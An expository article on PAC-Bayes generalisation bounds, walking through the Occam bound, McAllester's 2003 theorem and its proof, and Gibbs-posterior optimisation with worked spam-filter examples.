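# PAC-Bayes Bounds for Stochastic Model Selection and Their Use in Certifying Learned Systems

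## Generalisation bounds, priors and randomly drawn predictors

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that put an upper limit on the error a learned predictor will make on new data. They apply when the learner produces a probability distribution over models and makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from it. The limit depends on the average error of those models on the training data and on how far the learned distribution is from one fixed before the data arrived. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Bayes" refers to the distribution fixed beforehand, which plays a role similar to the prior in Bayesian statistics. The first bounds of this kind date from 1997 to 1999. In *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Alquier (2024) partly attributes the recent revival of interest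 to their success with neural networks.

### Loss, risk and the sample

Take a spam filter. An example x is an email together with its correct label, and a model c is a rule that labels emails. The loss l(c,x) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly c does on x. In classification it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so an average loss is simply an error rate. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, writes S for a sample of m examples and works with two averages:

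Training risk: l̂(c,S) = (1/m) Σ l(c,x), summed over the examples x in S

True risk: l(c) = the expected value of l(c,x) for a new example x

We can compute the training risk from the sample, but not the true risk, which would require knowing the whole distribution of future emails. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the true risk in terms of the training risk.

Any such bound needs an assumption that relates the sample to future examples. The usual assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that past and future examples all come from the same distribution and no example affects another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. In Langford's running example, rain forecasting, the assumption is a fair approximation for days that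 are well apart. It arguably fits spam less well, because spammers react to filters.

The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The true risk of a given model is a fixed, unknown number. If a thousand teams each collect their own m emails and compute a bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them will get a bound that is too low, and no team can tell from its data whether its own bound is too low.

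### From one model to a countable class

Start with a single model c, chosen before anyone looks at S. Its training risk is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean l(c). Hoeffding's inequality (a relative of the Chernoff bound) limits the chance that this average comes out misleadingly low:

Pr( l(c) − l̂(c,S) > ε ) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Alquier gives the short proof. For any t > 0, the gap l(c) − l̂(c,S) exceeds ε exactly when e^(mt·gap) exceeds e^(mtε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Hoeffding showed that the mean of e^(mt·gap) is at most e^(mt²/8), so the probability is at most e^(mt²/8 − mtε). The choice t = 4ε makes this smallest and yields the inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

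l(c) ≤ l̂(c,S) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

In Langford's example, a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If the bounds are allowed a 10% chance of failing, split between the upper and lower limits, the square-root formula puts the forecaster's true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows that to between 0.30 and 0.47.

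The argument fails for a model that the learner picked because it did well on S. Suppose 1,024 models label emails by tossing a coin. On average, one model will label every email in a sample of ten correctly, but its true error rate is still one half.

What the learner needs is a bound that holds for every model at once. The union bound provides it: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Let the prior P be any set of non-negative weights P(c) that sum to 1 over a countable class of models, chosen without looking at S. Allow model c a failure probability of δP(c), and put δP(c) in place of δ in the single-model bound. The allowances add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for all c simultaneously:

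l(c) ≤ l̂(c,S) + √( (ln 1/P(c) + ln 1/δ) / (2m) )

This is called the countable-class bound, or Occam bound. If M models have equal weight, ln 1/P(c) equals ln M. If the rain forecaster's author had given "no rain" a weight of 0.1 in advance and then used the 100 days for training, Langford's interval would widen to between 0.22 and 0.54.

The inequality covers every model, so it holds for c however the learner found it and however good the search was. The learner can supply c with a certificate, which is a number computed from the data that is at least as large as the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. McAllester contrasts the bound with a similar-looking 1991 result by the statistician Andrew Barron, which limits the selected model's expected risk in terms of the models' true risks. Those risks are unknown, so Barron's result can't be used to compute a certificate.

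The union bound can be almost tight. Langford constructs a learning problem in which each model uses its own feature and the models err independently, given the label. On this problem, the exact binomial version of the Occam bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², where the permitted probability is δ. A tighter bound must therefore use information beyond m, δ, P(c) and the training error, such as similarity between the models. In the extreme case where all the models are identical, the bound for a single model would suffice.

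### Description length and real-valued parameters

The term ln 1/P(c) measures the length of c's description. We fix a language for describing models before the data arrive, in which no description is the beginning of another, and let |c| be the number of bits in the description of c. The weights 2^(−|c|) then sum to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. With this prior, ln 1/P(c) equals |c| ln 2, which is the same length in nats, units based on the natural logarithm (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Minimising the bound therefore trades a short description against a good fit, and the certificate is better when a shorter description fits the data well.

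*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) applies this bound to models with d numerical parameters stored at b bits each. A uniform prior over the 2^(bd) possibilities gives ln 1/P(c) = bd ln 2. For 1,000 parameters at 32 bits, this is about 22,200 nats, and with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the square-root term is 0.43. At 8 bits it would be 0.22. The term is about twice as large at 32 bits, even though the two versions of the model may behave almost identically.

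When parameters can be specified with unlimited precision, a prior with a continuous density, such as a bell curve over each parameter, gives every individual parameter setting probability zero. Then ln 1/P(c) is infinite for every c, and the bound is vacuous, meaning no better than what we know without data (here, that the risk is at most 1). Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, attributes this to the union bound, which is crude when many models have very similar losses and fails for a continuous class. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by applying the complexity penalty to a distribution over models instead of a single model.

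### Posteriors and the KL divergence

The posterior Q is any distribution over models that the learner chooses after seeing the data. Its training risk l̂(Q,S) and true risk l(Q) are the averages of l̂(c,S) and l(c) when c is drawn from Q. The charge for choosing Q is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior,

D(Q‖P) = the expected value, for c drawn from Q, of ln( Q(c)/P(c) )

with a ratio of densities in the continuous case.

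Two models are enough to see how it behaves. Let the prior give each of them 0.5, and let the posterior give them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

D(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Moving all the weight to the first model would give a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and leaving the weights alone would give zero. If the prior had given the first model only 0.01, the same 0.9/0.1 posterior would give about 3.82 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is infinite if Q gives positive weight to anything that has zero weight under P. It is not symmetric, since swapping Q and P in the first calculation gives 0.511 nats.

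When Q puts all its weight on one model, D(Q‖P) equals ln 1/P(c), the complexity term in the Occam bound. Spreading the weight makes D(Q‖P) smaller. Suppose a uniform prior covers a million models and 10,000 of them fit the data equally well. D(Q‖P) is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats if Q picks one of them, but only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats if Q is spread evenly over all 10,000. Similarly, if the prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, a posterior uniform on a stretch of width 0.01 also gives 4.6 nats, while a posterior on any single point gives an infinite divergence. McAllester's 2003 theorem replaces ln 1/P(c) in the Occam bound with D(Q‖P) and adds a small extra term.

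### Selecting, drawing and voting

A learner can use a posterior Q to make predictions in several ways. Suppose Q gives three spam filters weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and for some email the first answers "spam" and the other two "not spam". Selecting the filter with the most weight gives "spam", while a weighted vote gives "not spam" by 0.6 to 0.4. A stochastic predictor, also called a Gibbs predictor, draws one filter at random according to the weights and uses its answer, so it outputs "spam" with probability 0.4. It makes a fresh draw for every email.

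PAC-Bayes theory is mainly about the stochastic predictor, largely because it is mathematically convenient. The stochastic predictor's true risk is exactly l(Q), a weighted average of the risks of individual models. If the three filters have true error rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, the stochastic predictor's error rate is 0.086. The error rate of a vote also depends on whether the filters make mistakes on the same emails. Practitioners often prefer to average models. McAllester gives an example from speech recognition, where language models that blend statistics over one, two and three words do much better than a single compact model selected for its short description. McAllester expected averaging to beat random drawing as well, but left a better guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

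### What a bad prior costs

The derivation of the Occam bound used only the facts that the weights of the prior P sum to 1 and do not depend on S. It did not require the prior to be true, and it assumed no relation between the prior and the source of the data. Bayesian inference, by contrast, starts from a joint distribution over rules and situations, as McAllester puts it in the 2013 tutorial, so its conclusions depend on that distribution being reasonable. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and the posterior as unrestricted, so it need not come from Bayes' rule.

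A bad prior weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it. Graepel and Herbrich (2021), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers*, note that if the belief behind the prior is wrong, the bounds merely become trivial. The bound loosens slowly at first because the prior weight enters the penalty through a logarithm under a square root. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds a penalty of 0.05 to the training risk of a model with prior weight 0.1. The penalty is 0.09 at a weight of one in a million and 0.34 at 10^(−100). At 10^(−1000) it exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. A uniform prior over models with just 104 parameters of 32 bits each already gives every model a weight of about 10^(−1000).

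Choosing the prior after looking at S invalidates the guarantee. A learner could then give prior weight 1 to whichever model performed best on S, and the bound would include no penalty for the selection. A model that got ten labels right by random guessing would receive the same certificate as a model chosen in advance.

### The first bounds, 1997 to 1999

Bayesians had conjectured a link between how well a model generalises and its "evidence", the probability it gives to the observed data. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first formal version of this link, according to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. Its bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of models that agree with every training example. A version space with room for a larger sphere gave a better guarantee. The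 bound also depended on the dimension of the space, which is awkward for models with many parameters.

McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, replaced the sphere with an arbitrary prior. The results included the Occam bound and a much sharper bound, restated by Graepel and Herbrich, for models that make no training errors. The second bound has no square root and limits the true risk to at most (ln 1/P(c) + ln 1/δ)/m. A model with true risk r fits m examples perfectly with probability (1 − r)^m, which is at most e^(−mr), and applying the weighted union bound gives the result. For a prior weight of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.008, compared with 0.062 for the Occam bound.

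The 1998 paper also had a theorem about randomly drawn models, which could handle continuous classes. The learner picks a set U of models and draws from U in proportion to the prior. The divergence of this posterior from the prior is ln 1/P(U), which is finite whenever U has positive prior probability. But the models in U keep their relative prior weights, so the learner cannot favour the better ones. The journal version, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), presented these results as an alternative to the VC dimension, an older complexity measure that has a single value for a whole class of models, whichever one the learner picks.

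McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, removed the restriction on U and allowed any posterior. Despite the title, the guarantee was for the average risk of a model drawn from Q, not the risk of an averaged model. McAllester first derived a bound of roughly the form l̂(Q,S) + Σ Q(c) √( ln(Q(c)/P(c)) / (2m) ), then used a further inequality to replace the sum with a single square root containing D(Q‖P). Robert Schapire pointed out that bounding the average squared gap between true and training risk made the intermediate step unnecessary, and the 2003 paper used this approach.

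## McAllester's 2003 bound and its proof

The central theorem of the 2003 paper extends the Occam bound from single models to posteriors. McAllester allows any set of models, countable or continuous, any prior P on that set and any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent examples, the following holds for all posteriors Q simultaneously:

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + √( (D(Q‖P) + ln m + 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m − 1) )

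The expression ln m + 2 means (ln m) + 2, not ln(m + 2).

The left-hand side is the true risk of the stochastic predictor. The square root on the right is an allowance for the chance that the training risk is misleadingly low. It increases with the divergence of Q from the prior and, much more slowly, with the required confidence. The terms ln m + 2 are a by-product of the proof. For a fixed divergence, the allowance shrinks roughly as 1/√m, because m enters the numerator only through its logarithm.

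### A worked example

Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled emails and chooses a posterior with a training risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 20 nats from the prior. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 20 + 8.9 + 3.0 = 31.9. Dividing by 1,999 and taking the square root gives 0.126, so the certificate is 0.176. With 10,000 emails and the same training risk and divergence, the square root is 0.041 and the certificate is 0.091.

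An example from McAllester's 2013 tutorial shows how large a divergence of 20 nats is. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 over each parameter, and the posterior is the same distribution centred on a learned parameter vector Θ. The divergence is then half the squared length of Θ, so it equals 20 when Θ has length about 6.3, regardless of the number of parameters.

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the first certificate only from 0.176 to 0.184. Divergence has a much larger effect, as the certificate is 0.376 at 200 nats and vacuous at about 1,800 nats. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.077 even when the posterior is identical to the prior, so the theorem can't certify any risk below 0.077.

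When Q puts all its weight on one model, the theorem is slightly worse than the Occam bound. For a model with ln 1/P(c) = 20 and a training risk of 0.05, the theorem gives a certificate of 0.176, compared with 0.157 from the Occam bound. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, describe the PAC-Bayes theorem as tighter than the Occam bound apart from low-order terms, such as ln m + 2.

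A learner can offset the additional ln m + 2 by spreading Q over many models. Under a uniform prior, spreading Q evenly over k equally accurate models lowers the divergence by ln k, which exceeds ln m + 2 once k is above about 7.4m, or about 7,400 models for 1,000 examples. Some classes have many more equally accurate models than this. McAllester points to weighted mixtures of decision trees, which can include exponentially many trees with similar training error.

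### Searching over posteriors

Except on rare samples, the inequality holds for all posteriors Q simultaneously. As with the Occam bound, the learner can therefore try a thousand posteriors, compute the right-hand side for each and report the smallest value, with no correction to δ. The learner can even choose Q by minimising the bound, which leads to a Gibbs distribution.

The user must still fix P and δ before looking at the sample. The choice of P matters because the divergence often dominates the bound in practice, as *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) observes. If the posterior depends strongly on the data, the divergence is small only when the prior essentially predicts the posterior.

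*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* argues for a different formulation. It fixes a learning rule, which assigns a posterior to every possible sample, and bounds the risk of the posterior it produces. This makes explicit that Q depends on the data, which McAllester's wording hides. But the user must choose the rule before the data arrive, whereas McAllester's version also covers a researcher who sees disappointing results and switches methods halfway through.

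### The gap of a single model

The proof starts with one model c, fixed before the data arrive. Write Δ(c) for the gap |l(c) − l̂(c,S)| between its true and training risk. Hoeffding's inequality, used once in each direction, gives

Pr( Δ(c) ≥ x ) ≤ 2e^(−2mx²)

McAllester turns this limit on the tail into a limit on a mean, taken over the draw of S:

E_S[ e^((2m−1)Δ(c)²) ] ≤ 4m

The mean is largest when large gaps are as common as the tail inequality permits. The gap then has density 8mx·e^(−2mx²), and the mean is at most

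∫₀^∞ e^((2m−1)x²) · 8mx·e^(−2mx²) dx = ∫₀^∞ 8mx·e^(−x²) dx = 4m

(Strictly, this density has a total mass of 2, so a real distribution can follow it only above x = √(ln 2/(2m)). Starting the integral there gives slightly less than 4m.)

The calculation also explains the 2m − 1 in the theorem. If the coefficient of Δ² were 2m, the two exponentials would cancel and the integral would be infinite. Subtracting 1 makes the integral finite. Subtracting any other number a between 0 and 2m would also work, with 4m/a in place of 4m.

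### Averaging over the prior

The limit of 4m holds for each model separately, so it also holds on average for a model drawn from P. Since P does not depend on S, we can swap the two averages and take the one over models first. For each sample, define

Z(S) = E_{c∼P}[ e^((2m−1)Δ(c)²) ]

The mean of Z over samples is at most 4m. We can't compute Z, because the gaps involve unknown true risks, but by Markov's inequality it exceeds 4m/δ with probability at most δ. In the example with 1,000 emails, this limit is 80,000. The rest of the proof takes a sample for which Z ≤ 4m/δ and uses no further probability over samples.

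A limit on Z already says something about individual models in a countable class. Model c contributes P(c)·e^((2m−1)Δ(c)²) to Z, and this contribution can't exceed 4m/δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δ(c) ≤ √( (ln 1/P(c) + ln(4m/δ)) / (2m − 1) )

This is the Occam bound with a few extra nats. A model with a large prior weight can't have a large gap, since it would push Z over the limit. In a continuous class, however, a single model typically has prior weight zero and contributes nothing to Z, whatever its gap, so the proof has to use averages over Q.

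### Change of measure

The limit on Z concerns an average under P, while the theorem concerns averages under Q. The change-of-measure inequality connects the two. For any function f of the model and any posterior Q,

E_Q[f] ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]

*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a proof that takes only a few lines. If Q gives weight to something that has zero weight under P, the divergence is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, moving the divergence to the left-hand side gives

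E_Q[f] − D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( e^f · P/Q ) ] ≤ ln E_Q[ e^f · P/Q ] ≤ ln E_P[e^f]

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the last step, multiplying by P/Q cancels the weights of Q and leaves those of P.

In the earlier two-model example, the prior weights are 0.5 each, the posterior weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence is 0.368 nats. Let f be 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. The average of f under Q is 0.9, and the right-hand side is 0.368 + 0.620 = 0.988. If f is instead ln 9 ≈ 2.197 for the first model, both sides equal 1.978. The two sides are equal whenever e^f is proportional to Q/P, so with any penalty smaller than D(Q‖P), the inequality would fail for some f.

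McAllester's own proof maximises Σ Qᵢyᵢ over the values yᵢ assigned to finitely many models, subject to the constraint Σ Pᵢe^(βyᵢ) ≤ K. The Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which characterise a maximum under inequality constraints, give yᵢ = (ln(Qᵢ/Pᵢ) + ln K)/β. Averaging this under Q gives a maximum of (D(Q‖P) + ln K)/β. In the worst case, the gap is largest for the models whose weights the learner has raised most relative to the prior. McAllester extends the result to continuous classes by taking a limit of finite approximations.

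The inequality is much older than PAC-Bayes theory. Alquier traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by the statistician Solomon Kullback, and the general case to a 1976 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan.

Setting f = (2m − 1)Δ² and using Z ≤ 4m/δ gives, for every Q,

E_Q[Δ²] ≤ (D(Q‖P) + ln(4m/δ)) / (2m − 1)

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this inequality as the replacement for the union bound when the class is uncountable. The proof applies Markov's inequality to a single random quantity, Z, instead of giving each model a share of δ. The step from Z to every posterior is deterministic.

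### The square root and the constant

Two short steps finish the proof. The difference l(Q) − l̂(Q,S) is an average of signed gaps, so it is at most the average of their absolute values, E_Q[Δ]. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so E_Q[Δ] ≤ √(E_Q[Δ²]). Combining these with the limit on E_Q[Δ²] gives

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + √( (D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4m) / (2m − 1) )

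McAllester rounds ln 4m, which is ln m + 1.39, up to ln m + 2. This adds about 0.001 to the certificate in the example with 1,000 emails.

Because Δ is an absolute value, the same argument also shows that, on the same samples, l(Q) is at least l̂(Q,S) minus the square root. The drawback of using absolute values is that when Q mixes models whose training risks are below their true risks with models whose training risks are above them, the errors partly cancel in l(Q) − l̂(Q,S) but not in E_Q[Δ].

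The logarithm of m comes entirely from the 4m in the single-model step, which is a loose upper bound. The mean of Δ² is at most 1/(4m), so (2m − 1)Δ² is below 1/2 on average, and its exponential is usually small. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* later used a tighter estimate of this kind to halve the logarithmic dependence on the sample size.

### Where the assumptions enter

The proof uses independence and bounded loss only to apply Hoeffding's inequality. To see why independence matters, suppose the 1,000 emails consist of 100 independent emails, each copied ten times. The formula with m = 1,000 still gives 0.176, but the sample contains no more information than the 100 distinct emails, for which the certificate is 0.436.

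The bound requires a bounded loss because a sample can easily miss rare, very large losses. A model with a loss of one million on one email in a million and no loss on the rest has a true risk of 1, yet a sample of 1,000 emails has a 99.9% chance of showing a training risk of zero. The 2013 tutorial suggests capping the loss at a chosen threshold. The resulting guarantee applies only to the capped loss, so it doesn't limit the damage from rare, very severe errors.

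The proof can swap the averages over samples and models because the prior P does not depend on the sample S. If P could depend on S, a draw from P might always pick the model with the largest gap on S. The limit of 4m would then not apply, because it is for a model fixed in advance.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* shows that all three assumptions are used only to bound the mean of an exponential such as Z. Change of measure and Markov's inequality work without them, so dropping an assumption requires only a new bound on that mean. The paper derives such a bound for a Gibbs prior that uses the same sample as the posterior. It also shows that replacing 2mΔ² with other convex functions of the true and training risks gives other PAC-Bayes bounds, some of them sharper.

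### The 1999 version and later restatements

McAllester's 1999 proof was longer because it maximised the average gap, Σ QᵢΔᵢ, under the same limit on Z. At the maximum, Qᵢ is proportional to PᵢΔᵢe^((2m−1)Δᵢ²), and the extra factor Δᵢ means that taking logarithms does not give a simple solution. Schapire's switch to squared gaps removes this factor, and McAllester thanks him for both strengthening and simplifying the theorem.

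*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states the 1999 inequality with (5/2) ln m + 8 where the 2003 paper has ln m + 2. In the example with 1,000 emails, this raises the certificate from 0.176 to 0.205.

Several formulas go by McAllester's name. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* attributes to the 1999 paper a bound with ln(m + 2), possibly through a misreading of ln m + 2. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) credits the 1999 and 2003 papers with a bound that has ln(2√m) in the numerator and 2m in the denominator. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) calls the same formula "McAllester's form" but derives it from a sharper inequality that it credits to Maurer and Olivier Catoni.

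| Added to D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) | Denominator | Certificate for m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (5/2) ln m + 8 | 2m − 1 | 0.205 |
| ln m + 2 | 2m − 1 | 0.176 |
| ln(m + 2) | 2m − 1 | 0.172 |
| ln(2√m) | 2m | 0.166 |

All four certificates use a training risk of 0.05, a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05. The ln(m + 2) version does not follow from McAllester's proof, but it is safe to use because the ln(2√m) version is always smaller. The differences are modest here, but anyone comparing published certificates needs to check which formula produced each one.

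### Barron's bound

McAllester compares these guarantees with Andrew Barron's 1991 result for a learner that selects the model c* with the smallest sum of training risk and √(ln(1/P(c))/(2m)). For error rates, Barron's theorem gives

E_S[l(c*)] ≤ min over c of ( l(c) + √( ln(1/P(c)) / (2m) ) ) + √(2π/m)

This bounds the average risk over repeated samples, not the risk on a particular sample, so it can't serve as a certificate. It does show how close the learner can expect to come to the best available model, which a certificate does not. Alquier points out that a certified risk of 0.12 doesn't show whether more data would reduce it or whether 0.12 is the best that the class of models can achieve.

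The proof of the Occam bound also yields a guarantee in terms of true risks, and this one holds for individual samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that minimises the Occam bound has a risk of at most

min over c of ( l(c) + √( 2(ln(1/P(c)) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) )

Suppose one model has a true risk of 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.01, and the learner has 1,000 examples. Barron's bound limits the average risk of the selected model to 0.177. McAllester's alternative, with δ = 0.05, limits its risk to 0.179 on at least 95% of samples. This guarantee is more informative, and the limit is almost the same. Like the Occam bound, both bounds are vacuous for continuous classes.

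Some results for averaged models have a much smaller penalty. McAllester cites work by Catoni and Yuhong Yang on density estimation, which estimates the probability distribution that produced the data. For a Bayesian average of candidate distributions, the expected divergence from the true distribution is at most that of any single candidate plus ln(1/P)/m, where P is that candidate's prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, this penalty is 0.005, while the corresponding square-root term in Barron's bound is 0.048. However, the two penalties apply to different losses. This guarantee also holds only in expectation and becomes vacuous for continuous classes.

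### Guarantees from online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and the algorithm predicts each label before seeing it. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, gives each predictor in a set, called an expert, a weight and lowers the weights of those that make mistakes. It performs nearly as well as the best expert on any sequence of examples. This guarantee does not assume that the examples are independent, so in that respect it is stronger than McAllester's.

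McAllester identifies two ways in which it is weaker. Most of these algorithms weight experts by a Gibbs distribution, in proportion to the prior weight times e^(−β × loss), and the user must choose β before any data arrive. The best trade-off between prior weight and fit depends on the data, so a β chosen in advance may not achieve it. The 2003 theorem lets the learner adjust β after seeing the data, because it holds for every posterior.

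The second limitation is that an online guarantee requires the algorithm to find all the experts that perform well, which may be infeasible in a large class. Finding one simple expert that fits the data is not enough. A PAC-Bayes certificate, by contrast, remains valid even if the search is incomplete.

McAllester credits Warmuth with inspiring the 2003 paper and emphasising the analogy between the two settings. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) made the connection direct by deriving generalisation bounds from an analysis of regret, the amount by which an online algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

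## Which posterior minimises the bound

The posterior with the smallest certificate is the one that minimises the right-hand side of McAllester's bound, which we can call B(Q):

B(Q) = l̂(Q,S) + √( (D(Q‖P) + K) / (2m − 1) ), where K = ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2

Putting all the weight on the model with the lowest training loss minimises the first term but can make the divergence large. Leaving Q equal to P makes the divergence zero but ignores the data. Theorem 2 of the 2003 paper shows that for a finite class the best compromise is a Gibbs distribution, which reweights the prior by training loss:

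Q_β(c) = P(c)·e^(−β·l̂(c,S)), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

The derivation asks what happens to B when the learner adds a little weight to model c. The training risk changes at the rate l̂(c,S), and the divergence at the rate 1 + ln(Q(c)/P(c)). By the chain rule, the square root changes 1/β times as fast as the divergence, where

β = 2√( (2m − 1)(D(Q‖P) + K) )

Where B is at its minimum, shifting weight from one model to another can't lower it. The sum l̂(c,S) + (1 + ln(Q(c)/P(c)))/β must therefore be the same for every model, and solving for Q(c) gives the Gibbs form. Every model with positive prior weight also has positive posterior weight, because ln Q(c) goes to minus infinity as Q(c) approaches zero, so moving a tiny amount of weight to a model that has none always lowers B.

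The derivation also shows that 1/β is the rate at which the risk certificate rises per nat of divergence. In the earlier example with 1,000 emails, a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, β would be about 505, so an extra nat adds about 0.002 to the certificate. At that β, if two models have equal prior weights and one has a training error one percentage point higher, it gets 1/156 of the other's posterior weight.

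### Several solutions for β

The formula for β contains D(Q_β‖P), which depends on β, so the learner has to find a value of β that the formula maps to itself. At least one such value exists because, in a finite class, D(Q_β‖P) rises with β but never exceeds a fixed limit. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a uniform prior over a million models, every solution lies between 308 and 454.

McAllester warns that B(Q_β) can have several local minima, even several that satisfy the equation. This can happen with only two spam filters, a simple one with a training error of 0.20 and almost all the prior weight, and a complicated one with a training error of 0.05 and a prior weight of 10^(−30), equivalent to a description of about 100 bits. With the same m and δ, β ≈ 309 and β ≈ 805 both satisfy the equation at a local minimum. At β ≈ 309, nearly all the weight stays on the simple filter and the certificate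 is 0.277. At β ≈ 805, nearly all of it is on the complicated filter and the certificate is 0.251. Between these two values of β, B rises to 0.282.

The rise comes from the square root, which makes the first nats add the most to the bound. A nat adds 0.0032 near the prior but only 0.0012 near the complicated filter. An algorithm that starts at the prior and moves weight in small steps will stop at the worse solution.

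For a small finite class, the learner can compute B(Q_β) for many values of β. *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) instead derives self-referring equations of this kind for several PAC-Bayes bounds and solves them by repeated substitution. In its experiments the iteration always converged quickly, including in cases where a general-purpose solver failed. But the iteration converges to a stationary point, which may not minimise the bound.

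### A band of training losses

Theorems 3 and 4 show that a much simpler posterior does almost as well. They apply to models with real-valued parameters. Let p(t) be the density of training losses under the prior, so that p(t) is large when many models, weighted by the prior, have a training loss near t. Let t* be the value between 0 and 1 that minimises

t + √( (ln(1/p(t)) + K) / (2m − 1) )

The simple posterior keeps the models whose training loss lies between t* and t* + 1/m, discards the rest and rescales the prior weights. Theorem 3 says that its certificate is at most

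t* + 1/m + √( (ln(1/p(t*)) + ln m + K) / (2m − 1) )

Theorem 4 says that no posterior has a certificate below

t* + √( (ln(1/p(t*)) + K) / (2m − 1) )

The two limits differ only by 1/m and an extra ln m under the root. If t* = 0.05, ln(1/p(t*)) = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, no posterior can bring the bound below 0.155, and the band brings it to 0.171 or less.

For the upper limit, the divergence of the band posterior is the negative logarithm of the band's prior probability. That probability is at least p(t*)/m if the density does not decrease over the band. For the lower limit, McAllester shows that any posterior has a divergence of at least the average of ln(1/p) over its training losses. Jensen's inequality then implies that B(Q) is at least an average of the expression that t* minimises.

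Both theorems assume a loss between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the parameters, and a prior with a continuous density. Theorem 3 also requires t* ≤ 1 − 1/m and a density p that does not decrease over the band. McAllester considers the last condition mild because a differentiable p must be increasing at t*, or a slightly smaller t would do better. The theorems do not cover ordinary error rates, because a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 jumps as the parameters change. Continuity also does not guarantee that p exists, because if the loss is constant over a region of parameter space, a single training loss can have positive prior probability.

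The 1998 theorem already covered posteriors of this kind. They cannot favour the better models in the band, but this raises the bound only slightly. The Gibbs distribution concentrates on roughly the same training losses as the band. Its training losses have a density proportional to p(t)e^(−βt), which peaks where ln p(t) rises at the rate β. At t*, ln p(t) rises at the rate 2√((2m − 1)(ln(1/p(t*)) + K)), which is the formula for β with ln(1/p(t*)) in place of the divergence.

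The minimised bound therefore depends on how much prior probability lies near the lowest losses. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* studies this for models with many parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, the true risk rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, so the prior probability of being within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^(d/2). This gives a complexity term of about (d/2) ln m. In an overparameterised model, many directions leave the risk unchanged and add nothing to this term. The real log canonical threshold then replaces d/2 and can be much smaller.

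### A million candidates

A finite example shows when randomising gives a tighter bound. Suppose a learner has 1,000 emails, δ = 0.05 and a million candidate spam filters with equal prior weight. On these emails, 100,000 of the filters have an error rate of 0.05 and the rest do much worse.

If the learner picks one good filter, the Occam bound includes a term of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats and gives a certificate of 0.142. If the learner spreads Q evenly over all 100,000 good filters, the divergence is only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and McAllester's bound gives 0.134 even though it adds ln m + 2 ≈ 8.9 nats. The break-even point is about 7,400 good filters. With only 1,000, McAllester's bound would give 0.147, and picking one filter would be better.

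The break-even point depends heavily on McAllester's loose constants. The ln(2√m) version of the bound breaks even at 2√m, or about 63 filters, and gives 0.119 for the 100,000.

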